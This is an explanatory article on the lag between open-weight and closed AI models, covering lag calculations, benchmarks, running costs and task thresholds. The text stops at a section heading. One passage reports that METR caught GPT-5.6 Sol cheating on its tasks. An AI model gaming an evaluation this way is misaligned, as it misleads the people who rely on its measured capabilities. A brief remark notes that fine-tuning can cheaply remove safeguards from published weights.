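# Open-weight models' lag behind closed models, and when it matters for a task

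## Open-weight models, closed models and two ways to compare them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Both kinds include large language models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and people usually express the lag in time. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI collects its measurements, puts the average lag at four months.

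A number like that measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But someone who wants to use a model usually needs to know whether it can do a particular job, and a four-month lag may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the job.

### What downloaded weights allow, and what they cost to run

A model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and turns the result back into text. Anyone with the weights file and a program to run it therefore has a working model.

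A model can be open-weight without being open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) keeps the two terms apart because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. None of the sixteen notable releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

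Still, having the weights lets a user do much that a hosted service normally does not allow. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines, so its records never leave the building. A company can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on its own examples. Nobody can withdraw the version a user has downloaded or limit how often the user runs it. But Özcan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards at little cost, and that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can refuse a customer or retire a version.

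Running the largest models is expensive, mostly because of memory. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model, has 753 billion parameters. It uses only 40 billion of them for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. A compressed version still takes up about 464 gigabytes. NVIDIA's tutorial *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) uses a GPU that holds 252 gigabytes, so it links two workstations to run the model.

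In July 2026, a team at the Belgian research institute imec gave the same 64 programming tasks to several set-ups and reported the costs in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, finished the tasks in 101 minutes on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Renting the machine for that time cost $71.23, or about $42 an hour. The closed model Claude Opus 4.8 solved about as many tasks and cost $98 through Anthropic's paid service.

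Buying the machine and spreading its price over five years brought the cost of the batch to $13.84 if the machine was in constant use, or $46.12 at 30% use, before electricity and maintenance. imec also cites average use of 15 to 22% for machines that serve a company's own programmers. At 15%, the batch would cost about $92, only slightly less than Anthropic's bill. With eight sessions running at once, tasks on the machine also took about three times as long as with Anthropic's own coding tool.

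Bigger models cost even more. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.4 terabytes of weights, and imec had to move it to a machine that cost about 20% more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The article prices the GPUs alone at 25.6 million yuan, more than three million dollars. The two accounts presumably differ because Moonshot has many more users in mind than imec, which served 16 sessions at a time, slowly.

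Open-weight models that fit on a single GPU are weaker. One of them, Qwen3.6, solved 37% of imec's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%. When people quote a lag of a few months, they mean the very large open-weight models, which hardly anyone can run at home.

Most users of the largest open-weight models don't run them on their own machines, since other companies host the models and sell access by the token. In October 2026, the price tracker ModelIndex.ai listed 42 providers of GLM-5.3 in *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Moonshot sells its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) calculated in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who use a hosted model give up some of the privacy and control of a private machine, but they can change hosts and keep the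 same model.

### The leading models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on most general comparisons. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which is training on tasks after a model has learned from a large amount of text. Moonshot opened the paid service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November, so the model was technically closed for about its first two weeks. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August. The newest of the group is Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work that the American company Amazon (2026) released on 1 December.

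Closed models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 family. Together they mark the frontier, which here means the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and composite indices

Claims about which models are ahead rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Terminal-Bench Science, for instance, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model has to carry out by typing commands into a computer. A task counts as solved only if the result passes all of its tests, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

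When Amazon launched Ergo, it published scores for open-weight and closed models side by side. Most of the scores come from Amazon's own runs and some from independent leaderboards. The selection below includes GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
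|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in the table. On Terminal-Bench Science, it gets about half of Fable 5.2's score, and GLM-5.3 scores near zero. Results differ even between the two coding benchmarks. Amazon had a commercial incentive to make Ergo look good, but it published several rows in which Ergo loses to Kimi, and the unevenness is far too large to be explained by favorable test conditions.

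Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In First Proof (2026), where expert reviewers grade AI systems on research mathematics, GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly for $36 when tested directly. ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, and small differences between models deserve little trust. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3 in Amazon's runs, 65.7 in those of its developer, Moonshot, and 67 in those of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The last of these puts Kimi ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but Moonshot's own figures put Opus narrowly ahead.

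Several organisations combine benchmarks into a composite index, a single number for general capability, so that readers don't have to compare models benchmark by benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses fixed weights in its Intelligence Index. Version 5, from 27 October, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46.

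Opus beats Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions with a weight of 10%, and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which has a weight of 15%. If the index is a plain weighted average of such scores, these two benchmarks account for nearly 7 points of the 12-point gap. A firm that needs neither exam answers nor scientific research could reasonably ignore more than half of the gap.

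The choice of tests matters just as much. Under the previous version of the index, the gap between the same two models was 3 points, 55 against 58. Within a week it grew to 12, though neither model had changed, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some benchmarks with harder ones. The gap can also change when a single model's weights are released. On 27 October, Kimi's weights were not yet out, and the best models anyone could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, 26 points behind Opus.

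Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits one scale to results from many benchmarks, jointly estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, rather than fixing weights in advance. This allows comparisons between models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks, including models released years apart. The four-month average at the start of this section corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points.

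### How far behind, and able to do what?

A lag in days measures relative capability, which is how a model compares with other models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Ergo 177 days behind. The lag doesn't measure absolute capability, which is what a model can do regardless of what other models can do. An open-weight model could be 93 days behind when even the frontier models are useless for some task, or when they passed the level the task requires long ago.

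An accounts department might want to copy the supplier, date and amount from each incoming invoice into a database. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of work with two models that are now old, the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-weight Mistral-small. Artificial Analysis measures something similar in its Decision Index, a narrower composite whose largest part consists of 1,500 résumés, receipts and invoices, and research papers. Each document has 15 answers to find and counts as one decision. A firm has to test a model on its own invoices to find out whether it is accurate enough. If an open-weight model gets practically all of them right, the department would gain almost nothing from a model that can also do research-level physics, and it would not notice whether the lag was three months or a year.

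A mathematician who wants to prove an open theorem, one that nobody has yet proved, is in a very different position. The nearest test is First Proof's third batch, from October 2026. Its ten problems were easier than open theorems in one respect, since mathematicians had already found solutions of at most 12 pages. The best closed system solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3 solved none, at a total cost of about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors, so none can be counted as a near success. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a lag in this field of ten months or more. The result may already understate what open-weight models can do, since it covers one system on ten problems and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a few weeks later, but those limits alone can hardly explain a score of zero against nine.

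The department can therefore ignore the lag and choose the cheaper or more private model. For the mathematician, the lag may determine whether there is a proof at all. But if Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can't prove the theorem either, paying for a closed model won't help.

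## How the lag is calculated and why the figures disagree

Analysts calculate an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on a benchmark or composite index, then subtracting the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the formula D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached its score.

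Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about ten. They differ mostly because analysts use different tests, different rules for when one model has matched another, and different ways of averaging the results. Analysts rarely disagree about the models' release dates.

### The calculation for one day

Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which, unlike the Intelligence Index, keeps the same scale from year to year. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

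By 3 December, 29 days later, the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released an open-weight model with a higher score. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody does, and then it drops at once. Kimi could therefore be correctly described as two or three months behind that autumn, depending on the date.

The end date is also a choice. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but the model could not be downloaded until 4 November. Someone who wants to know how fast Moonshot catches up would use the October date, while someone waiting to download the model would use the November one.

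Amazon's Ergo scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June, so Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it. Raschka's other launch figures are lower, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

All these figures are less precise than they look, because two models seldom have exactly the same score. Kimi's lag of 64 days means that it beats every closed model released before 1 September but doesn't beat Fable 5.1. The figure doesn't show where Kimi's score falls between Fable 5.1's and the best of the earlier models'. This matters less than it used to, because the leading labs release models more often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that these labs now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the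 period up to 2024.

### Lag and score gap

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on 3 December with 368 points, so Kimi's score gap was 31 points. When a developer releases a new leading closed model, the score gap widens that day. The lag doesn't jump, because the release doesn't change the date on which a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337.

There is a rough conversion between them:

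score gap ≈ lag × the frontier's rate of improvement

Epoch AI's study of the first five months of 2026 found a gap of 8 ECI points and a lag of four months, which implies that the frontier gains 2 points a month. Eight points is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the Progress Index, Kimi's gap of 31 points and lag of 93 days imply a gain of about 10 points a month.

Converting a score gap into a time lag depends on how fast scores are rising, and that rate changes. Closed models passed 323 points on 9 June and 337 on 1 September, a rise of about 5 points a month, which was half the pace of the next three months. At the summer pace, a 31-point gap would have meant a six-month lag. Epoch AI found a similar change on the ECI, where the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The same score gap therefore represents about half as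 much time as it used to.

Epoch AI's own figures don't quite match the conversion. It measured the frontier's pace since September 2024 at 14 ECI points a year, or 1.2 a month. At that pace, closed models need almost seven months to gain 8 points, but the lag in the study is four months. Faster progress in early 2026 can't explain the difference, since GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April. The pace was about the same afterwards. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had 166 points and that two models scored higher.

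Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Because every ECI score is an estimate with a margin of error, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous threshold. An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, also ignored differences that weren't statistically significant, and it treated DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4 although their scores were 125 and 126.

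When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag for early 2026 grew from four months to six. The six-month figure is the better one for converting between the lag and the eight-point score gap, because the gap doesn't include the four-month figure's allowance for error. Eight points over six months is 1.3 points a month, close to the measured pace. The six-month figure is also better for comparison with Raschka's, since Raschka compares plain scores.

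### Averages over time and over benchmarks

The lag on a single day depends heavily on when the last good open-weight model came out, so most studies average it over time. For its October 2025 study, Epoch plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time from January 2023 onward, and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score level. This distance, the lag, averaged 3.5 months, though at 90% confidence the average could lie anywhere between 1.1 and 5.3. The vertical distance, or score gap, averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

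In May 2026 Epoch calculated the lag day by day instead. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found how long ago the best closed model was no better. Epoch describes the new lag of four months as slightly larger than the old one, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier study's interval and the two studies average differently.

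An average can also hide periods with no lag. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its launch.

A more laborious method measures the lag on each benchmark separately. An analysis from the spring of 2026 did this for 17 benchmarks, dividing each into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level, it measured the time from when the first closed model passed it to when the first open-weight model did. This produced about 110 usable intervals. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

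This method can give longer lags than Raschka's even from identical data. Suppose one closed model scores 32% in January and a better one scores 43% in June, and the first serious open-weight model arrives in November with 42%. Raschka would compare it with the June model and report a lag of five months. The level-by-level count averages the five-month lag at the 40% mark with the ten-month lag at the 30% mark, giving seven and a half months. This is why Kimi K2.5's lag on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, came out at about ten months. Both methods are valid, since Raschka's measures the new model's lag and the level-by-level count measures how long people had to wait for a downloadable model at each level.

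The analysis has gaps because few benchmarks have results for every important model. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of the judgements about whether to keep an interval when a missing model might have been the first to pass a level. The human analysts overruled some of these judgements, always to include more data.

The lag can also be measured for a single ability. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three builds of IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If progress was even, the best score rose roughly 5 percentage points a month, and a seven-month lag would correspond to a gap of about 36 points. The test is small, however. If all photos count equally, one more or one fewer correct answer would change the estimated lag by about ten days at that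 rate. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart give a lag of 6 to 7 months.

| Estimate | Scores and averaging | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025, average over score levels | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026, average over days | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | nine public benchmarks, level by level | 4–6 months |
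| Same analysis | eight private benchmarks, level by level | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 60 photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |

### The same model on different tests

The effect of the choice of tests is clearest where two analysts have measured the same models. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1's lag at 130 days. Counting back from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers. So on the Progress Index, R1 had caught up with o1-preview by the time it was released.

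Cloutier and colleagues ran a different set of tests from that time, including competition mathematics and the exam questions of Humanity's Last Exam. R1 still scored 12 points below the closed model on their composite. Open-weight models closed that gap only with a revised R1 in May 2025, a lag of eight and a half months. That is twice the lag in the other calculation, which used the same closed model.

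Estimates for Kimi K3 vary even more. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite for computer-based work, it scores above Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But in First Proof's research mathematics, it seemed to be ten months or more behind. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 30 wins against Claude Opus 4.8, 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Fable 5. A chart drawn only from those 12 wins could show Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5 using accurate numbers.

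A broad index limits this kind of selection, but someone still chooses what goes into it. The ECI and Artificial Analysis's indices are both broad, yet they still seem to give quite different lags under the strict rule. Epoch gets six months for early 2026, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, only 2.2 months behind. Part of the difference arises because Epoch also counts the days between releases, when the lag keeps growing.

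### Training for the test

Open-weight models trail closed models by less on public tests than on private ones. The usual explanation is that their developers train harder for the public tests. Sometimes the test questions get into the training data. More often, a developer builds automatically graded practice tasks that resemble the test, has the model attempt them repeatedly, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model then improves more on the test and similar tasks than on anything else.

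Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, describes a market for such practice tasks in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). He says the leading American labs pay very high prices for new tasks, and labs close behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the tasks later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese labs to keep up wherever someone can build a practice task that mirrors a test in the Intelligence Index. Epoch also gives training for public benchmarks as a plausible reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

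The lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones seems to support this strongly, but other factors could explain part of the difference. The two groups of benchmarks don't cover the same abilities. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private, so if open models were especially weak at reasoning, that would look like an effect of secrecy. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up at a host lowers the score. Some private tests also aren't entirely private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, which may have helped closed models reach some levels early.

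All of these would make the private lag look too long, so the true figure could be somewhat below 8 to 10 months. The direction is probably right, because people who use both kinds of model notice something similar. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their composite. They attribute this to the better software around Anthropic's model and to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks. Lambert finds open-weight models weaker in long sessions, where the user has to start afresh more often. These are impressions from a few expert users, and Lambert warns against making too much of them. Lambert calls the Chinese models "genuinely strong" and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

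The lag on a public benchmark is a fine guide for a job that closely resembles the benchmark's tasks, however the developer achieved the score. The lag on private benchmarks is a safer guide for work that no benchmark covers.

### Old tests, new models

A benchmark can only tell models apart for a few years, because nearly all models fail it at first and nearly all pass it later. In both cases the measured gap is close to zero, whatever the real difference. Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the history of language models into three periods with separate tests. For the period up to 2024, they use school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge. For the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, they use much harder mathematics and exam questions, and for the agents since then, long tasks in coding, research and customer service. Within each period, they set the best result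 at 100 and give each test equal weight in the average.

An index that applies today's tests to all models ranks the early ones less reliably. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index throughout and warns that the ranking of models from 2023 is noisy because they all score so low. It excludes one small model, Solar Mini, which ranks above several clearly stronger models on today's tests. The tracker's longest lag, 9.8 months, is a little suspect for the same reason. It comes from placing DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, level only with Claude 3 Opus. Using tests from the period, Cloutier and colleagues found DeepSeek V3 almost level with GPT-4o (94.1 against 95.5), which was only about seven months old at the time.

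Measuring the lag separately for each period is difficult because the result depends on which closed model is the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first important closed model of each period, and find that the time has halved with each period. It took eight and a half months for o1-preview and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook in April 2026. But GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. With only three periods, choosing 4.8 or 6 months visibly changes the trend.

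Other analysts see a different trend, or none. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, estimated a steady lag of about six months. These findings can all be true of the same models, since open-weight developers could get faster at matching the first model of a new kind while closed developers move on just as fast to the next. Still, the direction of the trend is too uncertain to extrapolate with much confidence.

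### Models still inside the labs

All of these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch similarly notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

Companies can take months to release a model after they finish training it. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. For Fable 5, they assume that Anthropic had finished the related model Mythos by mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counting from that date would increase Ergo's lag from 175 days to 289.

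That figure is unfair to Ergo, because Amazon presumably also needed time between the end of training and the release. A fair comparison would use the end-of-training date for both, but developers seldom publish those dates. This hardly matters to a company choosing a model, since it can't use an unreleased one. But the published lag probably understates how far apart the labs are in their research.

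### The abilities behind the average

Better data would solve some of these problems but would not answer Lambert's main objection, made in April 2026, that a single number hides which abilities the models have. Two models with the same index score can be good at different things, and what the index measures changes over time. Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. It went from chat and simple mathematics to complex coding and tasks in a computer terminal, and closed developers are now pushing into specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare.

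Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle in newer fields such as law because the training data is harder to get. Public code is plentiful, but a law firm's files are private. A model could then keep a steady lag on an index full of coding tests while falling further behind in the work companies have begun to pay for. Lambert admits there is very little evidence on these fields.

Lambert argued that the lag varies by ability, and in February named coding as the one field where open-weight models would stay close. Amazon's scores support the general point better than the specific forecast, since Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to Fable 5.2 on professional work. In coding, open-weight models have stayed close on DeepSWE but not on FrontierSWE v2, so even coding doesn't have a single lag. For this reason Lambert argued against averaging at all when Ai2 presented its own Olmo models.

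### What the lag measures well

Despite all this, lags are easier to compare across indexes than scores, because lags are all measured in time. Readers can't directly compare 31 points on the Progress Index with 8 points on the ECI, but they can compare 93 days with six months and ask why the two differ.

The lag is also useful for comparing developers, as long as the index, the rule and the day are the same. On 3 December, the lags of the best Chinese and the best American open-weight models differed by about three months. If the Progress Index gives too much weight to public tests, both lags are probably too low, but the difference between them is affected less.

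For a company, Raschka's calculation may be most useful for comparing an unfamiliar model with a familiar one. Few people know what 337 points means in daily work, but many used Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The calculation puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at about Fable 5.1's general level and Ergo closer to Fable 5. A company that was content with Fable 5.1 therefore has a good reason to try Kimi, although the match holds only for the average of the tests and Kimi may be better or worse at the company's own work.

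## What it means for a model to be good enough

In July 2026, Mozilla announced that open source AI "has crossed a threshold" and that its performance gap to the leading closed systems had narrowed to 3%. The narrower gap doesn't show that open source AI has crossed a threshold, because a gap only compares models with each other. To know whether a model has crossed a threshold, we have to specify what the job requires.

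### What goes into a threshold

A threshold is the lowest capability at which a model does a stated task at the required success rate and within a cost limit. Many users add conditions on privacy, speed or licence. An accounts department processing invoices, for example, might require a model to get the supplier, date and amount all correct on 98 of every 100 invoices, for at most five cents each, on the company's own machines, by the next morning.

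A task needs a rule for what counts as success, and sometimes the result depends mostly on that rule. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

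The required success rate depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correctly copied invoice saves $2 of a clerk's time, an unnoticed error costs $100 to put right, and the model costs one cent per invoice. With a success rate p, the department gains on average

2p − 100(1 − p) − 0.01 dollars per invoice,

which is positive only if p is above 98%. Now suppose a clerk checks every invoice for 50 cents and retypes the wrong ones. An error then costs only the wasted check and the model's fee, so the average gain is 2p − 0.51 dollars, and the model pays for itself from about 26%. The invoices and the model are the same in both cases, but the threshold is very different.

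In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. These are tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check.

A model can't make up for failing one of the other conditions by being more capable. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* gives two examples from licences. The Qwen licence restricts use in products with more than 100 million active users, and the Llama 4 licence has a clause that bans use within the EU. A European company bound by that clause can't use Llama 4, however well the model reads invoices. Similarly, a closed model may fail on privacy if the records must not leave the building.

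A score on a general index seldom works as a threshold for whether a model is good enough. Epoch AI warns that a value on its capabilities index means nothing by itself, and that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. METR found that models can handle tasks of similar length in software and mathematics, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. For making coffee in the real world, it put the task length Claude Sonnet 4.5 can handle at about two minutes.

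### Reaching a level and staying ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is an early and clear statement of the difference between reaching a capability and leading the field. It focuses on the cost of training. Training a model to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021, because hardware became cheaper and algorithms improved.

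Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f rises over time, so the same spending yields higher performance every year. This has two effects, which they adapted from a 2020 paper on data by Tucker and others. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer can reach higher performance on the same budget.

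They illustrate this with a "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes some level. The biggest spender gets it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. But the biggest spender keeps improving in the meantime, so by the time everyone can have Capability X, the leading model is far beyond it and as far ahead of the others as ever.

In the basic version of their analysis, Pilz and colleagues assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They later drop this assumption and note that publishing a model's parameters lets other people use it without paying to train it. Everyone who can pay to run an open-weight model therefore gets capability X on the day the weights are published, instead of the capability spreading gradually from richer developers to poorer ones. The lag is how long they have to wait for that day.

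The paper also describes one situation in which the leader's advantage is worth less than usual and one in which it is worth more. Some tasks have a ceiling above which more capability isn't useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and an app that responds to a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, others can catch up. In zero-sum competition, by contrast, the value comes entirely from beating an opponent. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can bring a large reward.

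This model is conceptual, and the authors make no claim about how steep the curves are in reality. It shows that access can spread while a lead persists, but not how many tasks have a ceiling or how low the ceilings are.

### Step, slope and rank

How much a lag costs the user depends on how the value of a task changes with capability.

A model's value for a task can rise in a single step, so that every model below some threshold is worth nothing and every model above it is worth the same. This is the case if a department needs 98% accuracy on its invoices and wouldn't pay more for 99%. The lag then matters only from the day a closed model reaches the threshold until the day an open-weight model does.

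The value of a model can also keep rising as the model improves. A research group might get more usable results from every improvement, however good its model already is. If that group chooses the open-weight model, it gets fewer usable results for as long as the gap lasts, and it has to decide whether the lower price or the added control makes up for the loss.

A model's value can also depend on how it compares with an opponent's. A trading program that detects a mispriced share within a second may earn a lot this year but nothing next year if another program becomes faster, even though its own performance hasn't changed. In such cases, being slightly behind can eliminate almost the whole payoff.

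The step is a simplification. Pilz and colleagues point out that most performance thresholds are gradual. For example, language models' ability to write coherent sentences improved quickly over a certain range rather than appearing suddenly. The sharp cutoff usually comes from the user, who accepts 98% and rejects 97%. Many tasks also combine the shapes, with little value at first, then a steep rise, then a ceiling.

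The value of a better model can vary by task, even for the same user. If a law firm uses a model to summarise old contracts for its own files, improvements add little once the summaries are good enough. When the firm prepares to argue in court against a firm with its own model, it also matters how the two models compare.

### From a gap in capability to a gap in success

The curve behind indices such as the ECI shows what a given gap does to success rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses an approach similar to item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

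expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as the model's capability increases.

The quantity α(C − D) is measured in logits, the units of log odds. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so 99% corresponds to about 4.6 logits. If a closed model is one logit ahead of an open-weight model on every task, its odds of success are always about 2.7 times as high, but the difference in success rates depends heavily on the task.

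| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 points |
| Middling | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Hard | 27% | 12% | 15 points |

The gap matters for a task only when the success rate a user needs falls between the two models' rates on that task. A user who needs 95% can use either model for the easy task and neither for the other two, so the gap doesn't matter. A user who needs 98% can use only the closed model, even for the easy task. A user who checks all the results and accepts 60% can use either model for the easy task but needs the closed one for the middling task.

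The number of logits that one ECI point is worth, called the slope, differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The eight-point gap that Epoch measured in early 2026 is therefore about 0.6 logits on WeirdML and 1.7 on ARC-AGI. Where the closed model scores 50%, the open-weight model would be expected to score about 35% on WeirdML and 16% on ARC-AGI. A company's own task also has a slope, but usually nobody has measured it.

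The formula predicts a model's average score over a whole benchmark, and the table applies it to single tasks only as an illustration. Real gaps vary across types of work. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 entered a ranking for website code in first place but was well behind Claude Fable 5 in professional knowledge work. If the gap in logits were constant, the same model would lead in every type of work.

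### Twenty steps in a row

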